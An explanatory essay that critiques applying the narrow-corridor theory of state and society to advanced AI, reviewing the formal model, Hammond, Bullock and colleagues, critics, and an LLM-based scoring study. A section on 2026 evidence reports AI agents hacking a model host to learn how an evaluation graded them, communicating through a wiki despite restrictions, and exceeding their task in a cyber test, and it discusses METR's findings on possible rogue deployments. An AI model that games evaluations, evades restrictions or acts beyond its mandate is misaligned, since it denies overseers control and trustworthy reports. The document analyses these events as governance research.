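# Critiques of applying Acemoglu and Robinson's narrow corridor to advanced AI

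## What is the narrow corridor, and how has it been applied to AI?

The narrow corridor is a theory of how countries gain and lose political liberty, developed by MIT economist Daron Acemoglu and University of Chicago political scientist James Robinson. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), they argue that liberty needs both a state strong enough to control violence, enforce laws and provide public services, and a society organised well enough to hold that state in check. People live under despotism if the state dominates, and with disorder or under the rule of custom if it is too weak. The corridor is the range between these outcomes, where the power of the state and the power of society stay balanced and both can grow. Since 2023, some writers on AI have borrowed the idea because AI could add much more power to one side than to the other.

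Chapter 1 of the book opens with three rival predictions, one of them about AI. Francis Fukuyama, in 1989, expected every country to converge on liberal democracy. Robert Kaplan, in 1994, expected anarchy to spread, starting in West Africa. Yuval Noah Harari, in a 2018 article, expected advances in AI to bring "digital dictatorships", in which governments monitor and even dictate how people communicate and think. Acemoglu and Robinson think all three futures are possible, for different countries, and offer their theory as a way to work out which country is heading where.

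### Leviathans, the cage of norms and the Red Queen

The book borrows the term "Leviathan" from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who named the state after the biblical sea monster and argued that any state able to keep people in awe was better than a war of all against all. Acemoglu and Robinson agree that states reduce violence but think the kind of state matters. An Absent Leviathan is too weak to keep order or protect rights, as in much of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A Despotic Leviathan is capable and uses its capacity to dominate people, as in Nazi Germany or Mao's China. A Shackled Leviathan is just as capable, but people outside the elite can restrain it. States inside the corridor are of this kind. A Paper Leviathan, common in former colonies, has the offices and titles of a government and often behaves despotically, but can enforce little. Its rulers avoid building capacity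 because they fear it would mobilise the public against them.

Acemoglu and Robinson's definition of despotism matters for the later argument about AI. They consider a state despotic because ordinary people have no say in how it uses its power, and repression follows from that. They point out that the United States government holds a huge amount of information about its citizens and mostly does not use it to repress them. So better surveillance takes a country out of the corridor only if people lose the ability to control how officials use it.

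A weak state does not guarantee freedom either. Acemoglu and Robinson follow the philosopher Philip Pettit in defining liberty as the absence of dominance, or not having to live at someone else's mercy. By that definition, people in a peaceful society without a state can still be unfree. The Akan of West Africa settled disputes through custom and village hearings, and trade flourished. But anyone without a protector risked capture by slave traders, so people attached themselves to chiefs and kin groups and accepted subjection in return for protection. Families handed over relatives as pledges for debts. Acemoglu and Robinson call these customs the cage of norms. They think it usually restricts women most, but a capable state can loosen it.

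In the book, a state becomes strong without becoming despotic through the Red Queen effect, named after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. Athens is the main early example. In 594 BCE the reformer Solon cancelled debts that had turned citizens into bondsmen, let anyone bring a lawsuit, and moved the enforcement of law from kin groups to public officials. Cleisthenes, whom a popular uprising brought to power in 508 BCE, built a tax system and formalised ostracism, a vote by which citizens could banish a powerful man for ten years. In both cases the power of both state and society rose. But if each side sets out to destroy the other, as in Weimar Germany, the country can fall out of the corridor.

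### The formal model

The book presents this account through history. *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2022), published in the *American Political Science Review*, models it mathematically. The model has two players, an elite that controls the state and a society made up of everyone else. Each has a stock of capacity between 0 and 1, written *s* for the state and *x* for society. Both stocks depreciate at a constant rate δ, so each side has to invest just to maintain its capacity.

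Investment becomes less costly as a side grows. Below a threshold γ, each unit of investment carries an extra cost equal to the side's distance from the threshold (γ − *x* for society). Above the threshold, there is no extra cost. The reasoning is that a first tax service needs trained, paid and supervised officers all over the country before it collects much, while extending an existing one costs less. The same reasoning applies to a first national protest movement.

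The two sides then contest the economy's output, and the winner takes all of it. The elite wins if *s* is at least *x* plus a random term that stands for luck. A small increase in capacity therefore raises a player's chance of winning at the rate *h*(*x* − *s*), which is highest when the sides are level and falls as the gap widens. When the gap is wide, extra effort barely changes the odds, so the leader reduces its effort and the laggard gives up.

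Putting the pieces together, society's capacity grows only when

*h*(*x* − *s*) > *c*′(δ) + max(γ − *x*, 0),

where *c*′(δ) is the marginal cost of investing just enough to replace what wears away. The state's condition has the same form. Acemoglu and Robinson prove that three outcomes are stable under their assumptions. Both stocks can rise to 1, which they call an inclusive state and the book calls a Shackled Leviathan. Society can fall to 0 while the state settles somewhere between its threshold and 1, which is despotism. Or the state can fall to 0 while society stays above its own threshold, which gives a weak state, the book's Absent Leviathan. The starting point decides which of these a country reaches. The Paper Leviathan, with little power on either side, has no counterpart among the three.

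In the model, an inclusive state ends up with more capacity than a despotic one, because a dominant elite has no rival to keep up with. The same shock can also have opposite effects depending on where a state starts. A war that strengthens the state may move a weak state into the corridor or push a balanced one out of it. Acemoglu and Robinson cite Switzerland as an example of the first and Prussia as an example of the second, with Montenegro as a case where war was not enough to build a state at all. The historical record may not support this reading.

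The three outcomes appear only when the players are short-sighted or fairly impatient. If both sides care enough about the future, the inclusive state is the only stable outcome, whatever the starting point. The danger of a permanent slide into despotism therefore depends on impatience, which Acemoglu and Robinson find plausible because elite families die out and states disappear in wars.

An earlier version, the 2017 working paper *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States*, describes the same contest, with the same three outcomes and shocks whose effect depends on the starting point. The two summaries differ mostly in emphasis. In 2017 Acemoglu and Robinson described players who invest to increase their "power", and traced weak states to a strong civil society, for example one with norms against political hierarchy. In 2022 they wrote of "capacity" and stressed that the state's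 capacity is productive as well as a means of control. The later wording is more useful for thinking about AI, since a tool that helps a government deliver services may also help it control people.

### Why the corridor is narrowest at the bottom

The growth condition also explains why the corridor is narrower for two weak players, who can tolerate a smaller gap in strength than two strong ones can. A player above the threshold needs only enough rivalry to cover the ordinary cost of upkeep. A player far below it must also cover the extra cost that applies there, and rivalry gives it enough incentive to do so only when the two sides are nearly equal in strength.

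The following illustrative figures are not from the paper, but they use the cost and luck functions from its simulation, with output set at 1. If the state is ahead and society stands at 0.35 or higher, society can keep growing with a gap of up to about 0.40. At 0.2 the limit is about 0.30, at 0.1 about 0.20, and at 0 it vanishes. The exact border also depends on how both sides move afterwards, but the corridor clearly narrows towards the bottom. This suggests that a given jolt is more dangerous to a country with weak institutions on both sides than to one where both are strong.

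A simpler example, again not the authors' own, shows what the theory implies for a new technology. Suppose society's power is 0.5 and the state's is 0.6, and the balance fails whenever the gap exceeds 0.2, ignoring that the real limit varies. A technology that adds 0.2 to the state alone widens the gap to 0.3 and breaks the balance. If it adds 0.2 to both, the gap stays at 0.1 and the balance holds. Adding 0.4 to society alone would also break the balance, because society would then be ahead by 0.3. On this view, the size of a technological change matters less than how evenly the state and society gain from it.

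### Hammond's "AI and Leviathan"

Samuel Hammond applied the corridor to AI in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays from the Foundation for American Innovation. The first essay opens with a thought experiment in which everyone suddenly gets cheap glasses that let them see through walls and clothing. A wearer might spot a friend's tumour early, but privacy and security would collapse at once.

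Hammond sets out the theory in the second Foundation for American Innovation essay, which criticises people who worry about AI safety for focusing on AI's direct effects and neglecting its effects on institutions. Early worries about the internet were about identity theft and cybercrime, but its larger effect was to help crowds mobilise against governments, as in the Arab Spring. Hammond argues that the size of a government depends on the cost of monitoring people and enforcing rules, and that AI will change those costs again. As evidence from an earlier period, Hammond cites Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso's finding that railways and telegraphs helped the US federal bureaucracy grow between 1817 and 1905 by letting politicians monitor distant officials. Hammond sees liberal democracy as the by-product of a particular technological balance, and thinks it may not survive if that balance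 changes.

Hammond warns of an all-seeing state, but expects liberal governments to weaken first. Constitutions limit what officials may monitor, while private companies face fewer limits and adopt AI faster. Governments that notice the threat to their authority will then be tempted to clamp down. Disorder, one way out of the corridor, thus gives rulers a motive for despotism, the other way out. As an alternative, Hammond proposes that institutions evolve along with the technology. Governments would use AI themselves, give up functions that it makes obsolete, and negotiate a new social contract.

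The third Foundation for American Innovation essay describes what happens if the US government adapts as slowly as usual. Regulators cannot keep up with the volume of activity, AI accountants make everyone's taxes harder to audit, and machine-written lawsuits overwhelm the courts. Companies and gated communities take over security, schooling and the settling of disputes, an arrangement Hammond calls techno-feudalism. After 2040, countries fall into three groups: police states and monarchies, failed states, and open societies with AI-equipped governments similar to Estonia's. These groups resemble the three outcomes of the formal model.

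Hammond calls this informed speculation, and the evidence is thin. The best concrete case is ride-sharing. In New York, taxis went from about 90% of trips to about 10% in five years, and control of the market moved from a public commission to private platforms. That was a striking loss of regulatory control, but only in one trade, and the city kept its police and its power to tax. The case also fits the corridor awkwardly because the winners were companies. In the book, society's power means citizens' ability to organise and restrain the state, and a platform with millions of customers does not obviously add to it.

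### Bullock, Hammond and Krier

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) present the fullest academic version of the argument in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that does at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on most kinds of mental work. They start from the premise that technology has shifted the balance before. For example, factory employment made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress, and democratic states responded with social insurance and collective bargaining.

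Bullock and colleagues see two paths to failure. In one, governments use AGI for surveillance and control and slide towards the Despotic Leviathan. In the other, AGI spreads faster among individuals and private groups than among governments, and the state loses authority until it resembles the Absent Leviathan. Much of the paper is about why the same capability can push either way. AI can let officials read vast streams of data in real time, but it can also help people hide money, invent identities and overwhelm regulators with the activity of billions of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. They describe the result as an arms race over legibility, the political scientist James C. Scott's word for how much of society a government can see. Easy monitoring causes problems even when intentions are good. Legislators write many laws on the assumption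 that officials will overlook trivial breaches, so a machine that catches every breach makes those laws harsher without anyone having voted for it.

Bullock and colleagues then follow AGI through three levels of government:

- At the level of individual decisions, AI agents could take over work that now needs an official's judgement. They might do some of it more fairly. US tax software singles out poor families for audit partly because their returns are simple enough for it to process, and a more capable system could examine the complicated returns of the rich. But nobody can punish an AI system as one punishes an official, and a single model in use across many agencies could repeat the same error everywhere.
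- At the level of organisations, agencies could turn into what the authors call system-level bureaucracies, in which software makes the decisions and few or no staff deal with the public. If people do control such systems, and nobody has deliberately built in ways for others to contribute, a handful of them will decide everything.
- At the level of democratic processes, AI models of individual citizens could give opinions or even vote on their behalf. Such tools might help citizens, but Bullock and colleagues ask whether they would be accurate, whether someone could manipulate them, and whether people who hand over their part in politics lose some dignity with it.

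The despotic path is most plausible at the organisational level, where AI could let rulers do without the many officials whose cooperation they now need. This could happen without anyone passing a repressive law. Bullock and colleagues also mention, more briefly, that AI systems might pursue goals of their own.

They propose remedies for both paths. To guard against an overbearing state, they want privacy-enhancing technologies, such as methods for analysing data while it stays encrypted, and research that makes the workings of AI systems easier to inspect. To keep the state from failing, they want governments to adopt AI under the oversight of human officials, and to update regulation and antitrust law for private users of AGI. They also recommend large-scale public deliberation, scenario planning and local experiments with new institutions.

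The paper has no measure of where a country stands or how fast state and society are each gaining power. Bullock and colleagues cite the 2019 book but not the 2022 model, and they do not discuss its thresholds or its assumption of impatience. The omission matters most for their remedies. Strong encryption protects citizens from a state that is pulling ahead, but where the government already struggles to collect taxes or trace criminals, it could put society further ahead of the state. Bullock and colleagues partly concede this by proposing legal exceptions for "authorized privacy piercing". In the formal model, the effect of strengthening either side depends on the existing balance, so the same remedies cannot be right for every country.

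## Is the theory sound enough to borrow?

If the right remedy depends on where a country stands, anyone applying the corridor to AI must be able to tell reliably where that is. They also need reason to think that the balance between state and society decides whether a country keeps its liberty. Reviewers of the 2019 book have doubted both. Some suspect that Acemoglu and Robinson chose cases to suit the theory. Others find "state" and "society" too broad to explain much, or wonder whether any event could prove the theory wrong.

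### Were the cases chosen to fit?

The book's evidence is a long series of histories, from classical Athens to modern Saudi Arabia. In *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive*, the economist Avinash Dixit (2021) admires the book's sweep but argues that Acemoglu and Robinson should also address examples that go against their thesis.

Prussian science is a possible example. The book links liberty to prosperity through innovation, because innovation needs creativity and creativity needs liberty. Yet nineteenth-century Prussia built some of the world's leading research universities under a monarchy that ordinary people could do little to restrain. A defender could answer that Prussian professors had more freedom than other Prussians, but if so, the kind of freedom that innovation needs can exist well outside the corridor.

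Even the book's main success story, Western Europe, has rival explanations. Acemoglu and Robinson trace it to the early medieval kingdoms, which combined a Roman model of administration with the participatory customs of Germanic tribes. A 2021 review in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation* points out that the historian Walter Scheidel argues almost the opposite in *Escape from Rome*. Scheidel holds that Europe grew free and rich because the fall of Rome left it without a central power.

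*State-in-Society 2.0* (Yuhua Wang, 2021) reviews the corridor alongside a third account, by the political scientist David Stasavage. In his account, medieval European rulers could not work out what their subjects produced, so they had to seek consent to tax them. Chinese rulers had a capable bureaucracy early on and did not need consent. Stasavage argues that the order of events matters most. If assemblies come before bureaucracy, people get used to acting together, and this habit may still constrain rulers once they have a bureaucracy.

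These accounts lead to different expectations about AI. If Stasavage is right, an old democracy might survive a large jump in the government's ability to monitor people, because its citizens learned to act together long before. Under the corridor theory, a large enough jump in one side's power upsets the balance however old the democracy is. European history is compatible with both accounts, so more examples from it will not settle which is right.

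Wang also criticizes the book's history for relying heavily on starting conditions. It treats China, for example, as a case of unbroken state dominance since the Qin dynasty of 221 BCE. This leaves little room to explain turning points, such as the collapse of a state that began strong. That is a serious gap for anyone interested in AI, because AI would matter to the theory mainly as a turning point.

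Statistical tests can partly make up for selective examples. In *The Expansive Corridor*, Murphy and O'Reilly (2023) tested the core of the Red Queen effect, the claim that a balance between the strength of the state and of society predicts later improvements in both. They plotted each country's path using a historical dataset of state capacity and found very little evidence for the effect.

This is the most damaging result so far because it bears on the mechanism itself. It is not decisive, because the indices may not capture the kinds of power that Acemoglu and Robinson have in mind. The hopeful half of the AI argument depends on this mechanism, because Hammond's proposal that institutions evolve along with the technology assumes that a state and a society of similar strength will push each other to improve.

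### Who counts as the state, and who as society?

Dixit also argues that the two categories, state and society, need to be broken down further, and English history shows why. The barons who made King John accept Magna Carta in 1215 acted as society in restraining the king, but they were also great landowners who held their own courts, raised their own troops and ruled over peasants. Parliament is even harder to classify, because it began as a check on the Crown and became the supreme authority in the state after 1688. Whether English society gained or lost power in those years depends on when the historian stops counting Parliament as part of society and starts counting it as part of the state.

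Weimar Germany, one of the book's cases, raises a similar problem. Acemoglu and Robinson put much of the blame for its collapse on landed aristocrats who preferred repression to compromise. But the Nazis were a mass movement that organised outside the state before taking it over. By the book's definition, their rallies and local branches added to the power of society until they took office.

Liberal Currents' *A Fraught and Narrow Corridor for Liberty* instead attributes such collapses to factions within society fighting for control of the state, which can happen while the state's capacity stays flat or even declines. As factional loyalty hardens, people care less about holding the government to account and more about keeping their rivals out of it. Acemoglu and Robinson do discuss such divisions in Weimar, in Allende's Chile and in Mandela's South Africa, but a single score for society can't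 capture them. A country could have plenty of organised, vigilant citizens and still lose its liberty because they are organised against each other.

A single score for the state also obscures the fact that a ruler's personal power and the strength of the state can move in opposite directions. Wang's example is China under the Tang dynasty (618–907), when a few hundred noble clans, linked by marriage, helped to rule the empire. They wanted a strong central government because it protected their relatives everywhere, and they were united enough to threaten the emperor. In later dynasties the elite was more fragmented and local, so emperors were safer from revolt but ruled a weaker state. AI might separate the two kinds of power again if it frees a leader from dependence on officials without making the government better at its work.

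The Cato Institute review also argues that state and society cannot both gain power forever, because the end point would be a state with total control over a society that could totally resist it. This objection holds if power means power over the other side, since one side's gain is then the other's loss. But both can gain power in the sense of capacity. For example, a government can get better at running vaccination campaigns while citizens get better at taking it to court. Acemoglu and Robinson's 2022 model is about capacity, but the book is mostly about power over the other side, and AI can affect either. Facial recognition that police use on protesters gives the state more power over society, while software that speeds up pension payments can increase the state's capacity without doing so.

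Broad categories can still be useful, as "firms" and "households" are in economics. They become a problem when the answer depends on how someone classifies a borderline case, as it did with Hammond's ride-sharing platforms, because the book has no rule for classifying such cases.

### Can anyone measure the balance?

Surdea-Hernea (2021), reviewing the book for the *Romanian Journal of Society and Politics*, finds no coherent account of how to measure the strength of the state or society, especially outside Europe. The state's strength is easier to measure than society's. Niskanen Center's *Good Data on Good Government* divides state capacity into the ability to raise taxes, keep order and provide public goods, and draws on existing indexes. It also notes that Acemoglu and Robinson use the term more loosely, to mean a state's ability to achieve its aims. Wang thinks researchers have yet to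 develop any reliable measure of society's strength.

In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Songhori (2026) tried to fill the gap by asking four language models, from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, to score twelve countries decade by decade up to 2020. The earliest series, for France, Britain and the United States, start in 1789. For each decade, a model first listed the main events and trends. Songhori then gave it that list, its own scores for earlier decades and a fixed scale from 0 to 10, and asked it to score the state and society separately. On the state scale, 0–2 means no effective central authority and 9–10 means near-total penetration of society. The exercise took about 1,600 calls to the models and cost roughly $15.

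Songhori assigned each country a type in advance and judged that most ended up where the book places them. Britain, France and the United States ended inside the corridor. China and Iran ended with dominant states, and Chile left the corridor with the 1973 coup and returned after 1990. These cases are easy, but the six below, for which Songhori gives final scores, show how much depends on interpretation.

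| Country | Type assigned in advance | Society | State | Songhori's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Shackled | 8.0 | 8.5 | Fits |
| Colombia | Paper | 6.4 | 5.7 | Fits, though close to the corridor |
| Zambia | Paper | 5.8 | 6.0 | Does not fit: inside the corridor |
| Lebanon | Paper | 4.8 | 1.9 | Fits |
| Somalia | Absent | 4.6 | 2.6 | Fits |
| DR Congo | Absent | 3.2 | 3.2 | Fits |

Colombia and Zambia have almost the same scores, yet Songhori treats one as a success for the theory and the other as a miss. Songhori's rule is that a country is in the corridor when its two scores are close. Congo's are equal, so it should be inside the corridor, or at least at its narrow lower end, but Songhori counts its low scores as confirmation of an Absent Leviathan. Songhori also gives India 8 or more for both state and society. In Wang's summary of the book, however, caste has kept Indian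 society too divided to monitor the state, and the state lacks real capacity. If the summary is accurate, India's scores contradict the book.

Songhori acknowledges only one miss, Zambia, and explains it after the fact. Zambia has had multiparty elections since 1991 and peaceful transfers of power, so the models' result may reflect real progress that the label does not. This is quite plausible. But if a match supports the theory and a mismatch only shows that the label was wrong, the exercise cannot count against the theory.

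Songhori also compared the scores with V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project that combines the judgements of many country experts. The more demanding test compares changes from one period to the next, since two series that both drift upwards will correlate anyway. A correlation of 1 means that the changes have the same rank order, and 0 means no relationship. For society, the correlation was positive in eleven of the twelve countries, ranging from 0.05 in India to 0.79 in Zambia, and was −0.30 in Congo. For the state, Songhori describes the correlation as near zero in most countries. Seven of the twelve are within 0.25 of zero, but the full range is from −0.33 in Lebanon to 0.79 in Somalia. Some of the extreme figures mean little because Congo, Zambia and Somalia each had only six periods to compare.

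The weak result for the state may come from the measure used. Songhori used V-Dem's measure of a government's authority over its territory, which is already close to its maximum for Iran in the 1880s and the early United States, so it can barely reflect the later growth of tax offices and ministries. Still, two reasonable measures of state power gave very different histories, and a forecaster estimating how far AI has shifted the balance would have to pick one.

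Agreement between the four models was moderate. Songhori measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Researchers usually treat values from 0.67 to 0.8 as good enough for tentative conclusions. The text of the paper gives an overall figure of 0.70 for society, but its table gives 0.66. If the table is right, the result for society falls just short of the usual minimum. It is also lower than the 0.68 for the state, which contradicts Songhori's statement that the models agree slightly more about society.

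A larger problem is that the test is partly circular. The scoring prompt describes the task as placing a country in the space of *The Narrow Corridor*, a book that the model's training data very probably discussed. In the one complete example Songhori prints, for Britain from 1829 to 1838, the model's first step added a note that Acemoglu and Robinson use this period as a case of movement within the corridor. That note went into the scoring prompt along with the events, and the model justified its scores as "balanced growth within the corridor". Songhori warns that the models' training data probably included V-Dem's data too, and so treats agreement with it as consistency with expert opinion, not proof of accuracy. Translating the prompts into five other languages moved the scores by only 0.3 to 0.5 points on average, but translation does not remove the models' knowledge of the book.

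A better test would leave out the theory, disguise the countries where possible, and have separate models score the state and society. Even then, accurate placement would show only that the corridor describes history well, not that balance makes both sides grow. Murphy and O'Reilly looked for that effect and mostly failed to find it.

### What would count against the theory?

Surdea-Hernea suspects that Acemoglu and Robinson added the Paper Leviathan to "patch their theory" when some countries did not fit the other types. Liberal Currents makes a similar complaint about the Red Queen effect. Acemoglu and Robinson use it to explain why a country stays free when the race goes well, but they also use it to explain nearly every kind of breakdown, calling it "out of control" when the race goes badly. An explanation that covers both results is of little use unless we can tell beforehand which to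 expect.

The book does offer some signs of this kind. In its account of Weimar, landowners had more to fear from democracy than industrialists or professionals did, because a government can take land more easily than factories or skills. This implies that countries with powerful landed elites should fall out of the corridor more often, which historians could check. It also suggests that if wealth shifts from people's skills to data centres, which a government can seize, the owners of those centres may come to fear democracy as the Prussian landowners did. Neither Hammond nor Bullock and colleagues discuss this.

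Defenders of the theory can reply that it is meant to discipline thought and need not predict anything. On this view, it prompts people who want a stronger state to ask who will restrain it, and people who want a weaker one to ask who will protect vulnerable people from their neighbours. Liberal Currents, despite its objections, calls the theory a useful foundation and points out that every good model leaves things out. Wang sees another benefit in the theory's ability to explain why the same pressure, such as war, affects countries differently.

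That is a good defence of the corridor as a source of questions, but it does not cover the forecasts that writers on AI make. They warn that AI could bring despotism or the collapse of the state. The theory would seem right whether a country became a police state, saw its government fall apart or stayed free, since in the last case one could say that state and society had kept pace with each other.

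Hammond makes some riskier predictions, for example that machine-written lawsuits will overwhelm the courts and that AI accountants will make taxes harder to audit. Court backlogs and audit results could prove these wrong. But the predictions follow from Hammond's view that private users will adopt AI faster than governments, so someone could make them without the corridor theory.

The corridor's own contribution is a set of conditional claims, and these do rule some things out:

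- If a government starts out level with society and gains far more from AI than the public does, liberty should decline. A country where it survived for decades despite a wide gap would count against the theory.
- If a state is too weak to protect people from local strongmen, a moderate gain in its power from AI should make them freer. If such gains usually led to despotism instead, the theory would be wrong about weak states.
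- Despotic states should end up less capable than free ones, as in the formal model. A despotic government that used AI to overtake free countries in capacity, and stayed ahead, would contradict this.

The last of these is in tension with warnings about all-powerful AI dictatorships. If the model is right, such regimes should eventually stagnate, though that would do little to help the people living under them.

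To test any of these claims, a forecaster would have to decide in advance who belongs to society, how to score each side, how wide a gap between them is too wide and how long to wait. Neither Hammond nor Bullock and colleagues do this. Songhori's scores are a start, but they are not yet enough for a test, because they put Colombia and Zambia in nearly the same place and the reader has to decide which of them is in the corridor.

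## Does the model still fit when AI systems act for themselves and AI power crosses borders?

Even a forecaster who settled all of this would still be scoring two players in one country. Advanced AI strains that design because it may bring in new players, and because much of its power sits in companies and data centres abroad. How much this matters depends on what the AI does:

- AI may be a tool. Police who use it to search camera footage gain state power, and campaigners who use it to search government accounts gain society power. The model can handle this as it stands.
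- AI may replace the workers, officials and soldiers a state needs. Citizens then lose leverage, meaning what they can withhold from a state that depends on them.
- An AI system, or a company that controls one, may become a power that answers to neither the state nor the public. The model has no axis for it.

Hammond writes mostly about AI as a tool. Bullock and colleagues touch on the other possibilities but keep the two-player framework.

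### A state that no longer needs its citizens

The corridor theory explains restraint on the state by how well people organise. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, argues that states have accepted restraint because they needed their citizens' labour, taxes and military service. A country that wanted a skilled workforce and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian ruler needs people to staff the secret police, and those people can refuse an order or join a coup.

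AI could weaken each of these ties. If AI systems produce most of what an economy makes, governments can fund themselves by taxing AI profits and have less reason to care whether citizens are educated or content. Automated police and military units would replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. If officials and judges rely on AI to draft and interpret laws, the law may become too complicated for ordinary people to use against the state. All of this could happen without a ruler who wants despotism. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate because rival countries do, because it saves money, and because software that stays under control doesn't take bribes or build its own power base. Automation might also reduce crime and petty corruption.

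The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and so has less need to bargain with taxpayers. Norway was already an established democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one, which suggests that institutions and habits can outlast some loss of citizens' leverage. But the parallel is limited because Norway and the oil monarchies still need their people as workers, officials and soldiers, and AI could remove that need too.

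The corridor can represent this loss as a fall in society's power. In the earlier example, with the state at 0.6 and a maximum gap of 0.2, the country leaves the corridor if automation cuts society's power from 0.5 to 0.3. This change is hard to notice because a union can keep all its members and funds while robots make its strikes harmless. An index based on associations, protests and elections might therefore leave society at 0.5. The share of tax that comes from wages and the number of people a government needs to run its police and army would be better signs. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of US national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century. A lasting fall would support their argument, and a steady share despite widespread automation would count against it.

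Lost leverage also undermines the Red Queen effect, the theory's usual route to recovery. A society that has fallen behind gains much less by organising harder if the state no longer needs what people threaten to withhold.

### Is AI a player in its own right?

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose treating some AI systems as a fourth "societal actor" beside the people, the state and enterprises. They don't mean that AI is conscious or should have rights. They count an entity as an actor if others must plan around it, have to treat its outputs as decisions, and can't easily bypass or override it. Companies and governments qualify, although neither has a single mind. A market doesn't, because it combines many people's choices and makes no decisions of its own. They argue that a fraud-detection system qualifies when a bank freezes a customer's account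 because the system flagged it.

One clear advantage of the proposal over the corridor is that enterprises have their own category, so nobody has to decide whether Hammond's ride-sharing platforms belong to the state or to society. It also shows imbalances that the corridor's two axes can miss. Suppose society's power is 0.5, the state's is 0.6, and an AI power's is 0.8. On a two-axis diagram the country still looks balanced, because the gap between state and society is only 0.1. Yet the AI power is 0.3 ahead of society, more than the example allows, and 0.2 ahead of the state.

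But the test for an actor seems too generous. One of the paper's cases is the algorithm that the British government used in 2020 to assign grades to students whose exams it had cancelled. Students had to treat the results as decisions and couldn't bypass them. Ministers still held the power, though, and after a public outcry they dropped the algorithm and went back to teachers' assessments. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues use the case to show how fragile an AI system's authority is, and they concede that its legitimacy is "entirely derivative" of the people and institutions that rely on it. The grading algorithm therefore looks more like an instrument of the government than a rival to it.

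The obvious reply to the proposal is that people own and direct AI systems and should answer for them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) take this position on responsibility in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, where they want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do. In corridor terms, liability would bring the problem back to two players, since courts could hold the company to account. It would work only where the state is strong enough to enforce the judgment.

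### The evidence from 2026

Events in 2026 weakened the claim that people direct these systems. Kapoor and Narayanan describe how hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Other OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, in a British government test of hacking skills, the company's Claude Mythos 5 model went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

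These agents did things nobody had told them to do, but that is far from holding power. To hold power for long, AI systems would need money, computers and electricity that nobody could cut off. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied an early step toward this in the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

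METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report bears more directly on whether people remain in charge. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend, was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it removed nothing.

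If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, AI systems are not yet a separate player, but better models will erode the limit that holds them back. Kapoor and Narayanan are more hopeful. They think known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in and that, with enough investment, control can keep pace with capability, though they admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which view is proving right. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that training may just teach models to do well on the tests. So any score for an independent AI power, whether 0.1 or 0.8, would be a guess.

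AI companies are a more likely third player for now. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to data on how much AI was speeding up its own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Companies commonly keep trade secrets, and many would not have let an evaluator in at all. Still, the public saw METR's conclusions without most of the reasons for them, and Anthropic decided how much to disclose.

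AI companies still have to answer to others, because they need chips, electricity and courts, and because a government can tax them or close their data centres. But citizens may have little control over a company even when the state can control it, particularly if officials depend on its products.

### Would more players turn the corridor into a tightrope?

Dixit conjectures that with more than two players the corridor may become a tightrope. A rough calculation, not Dixit's own, shows how this could happen. Suppose each player's power is scored from 0 to 1, every combination of scores is equally likely, and a country is balanced only if no two players are more than 0.2 apart. Then 36% of the combinations are balanced with two players, about 10% with three, and about 3% with four.

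Real players form alliances, but the calculation assumes that each stands alone. A state at 0.8 and a society at 0.5 are too far apart to be in balance. If a third power puts 0.2 of its strength behind society, the gap falls to 0.1 and the balance returns. An AI company that refused to build a surveillance system for the police would also narrow the gap, by holding the state back, while one that supplied the system would widen it. The number of players therefore matters less than whom the new ones side with. The 2022 model can't represent these alliances because it has only two players.

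This also suggests that the fourth-actor proposal could be useful even if AI isn't really an actor. Anyone applying the corridor could list the powers that matter in a country, including AI companies, and ask whom each would support in a conflict between the government and the public. This would be less elegant than a two-axis diagram, but it would identify cases where state and society are equally powerful and both depend on the same AI supplier.

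### One country at a time

Dixit also objects that the theory models each country alone, although outsiders sometimes decide the result. In 1968 reformers in Czechoslovakia relaxed censorship and won wide public support, until Soviet-led troops invaded. The balance between the Czechoslovak state and society can't explain that outcome. In South Africa, by contrast, foreign sanctions added to the pressure on the apartheid government.

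AI could make such influence routine. Suppose a government at 0.6 rents AI services from abroad that raise its power to 0.8, while society stays at 0.5. The country leaves the corridor, but the supplier, or the supplier's own government, controls the extra 0.2 and can withdraw it at any time.

AI power that crosses borders can limit even a capable state such as Britain. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham asks AI companies to be transparent and offers them a government institute's help with independent evaluations. He had called or planned to call the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI, which are American, and Google DeepMind, which has an American owner. Britain can make laws for its own market, but it has much less say over what a company trains in the United States.

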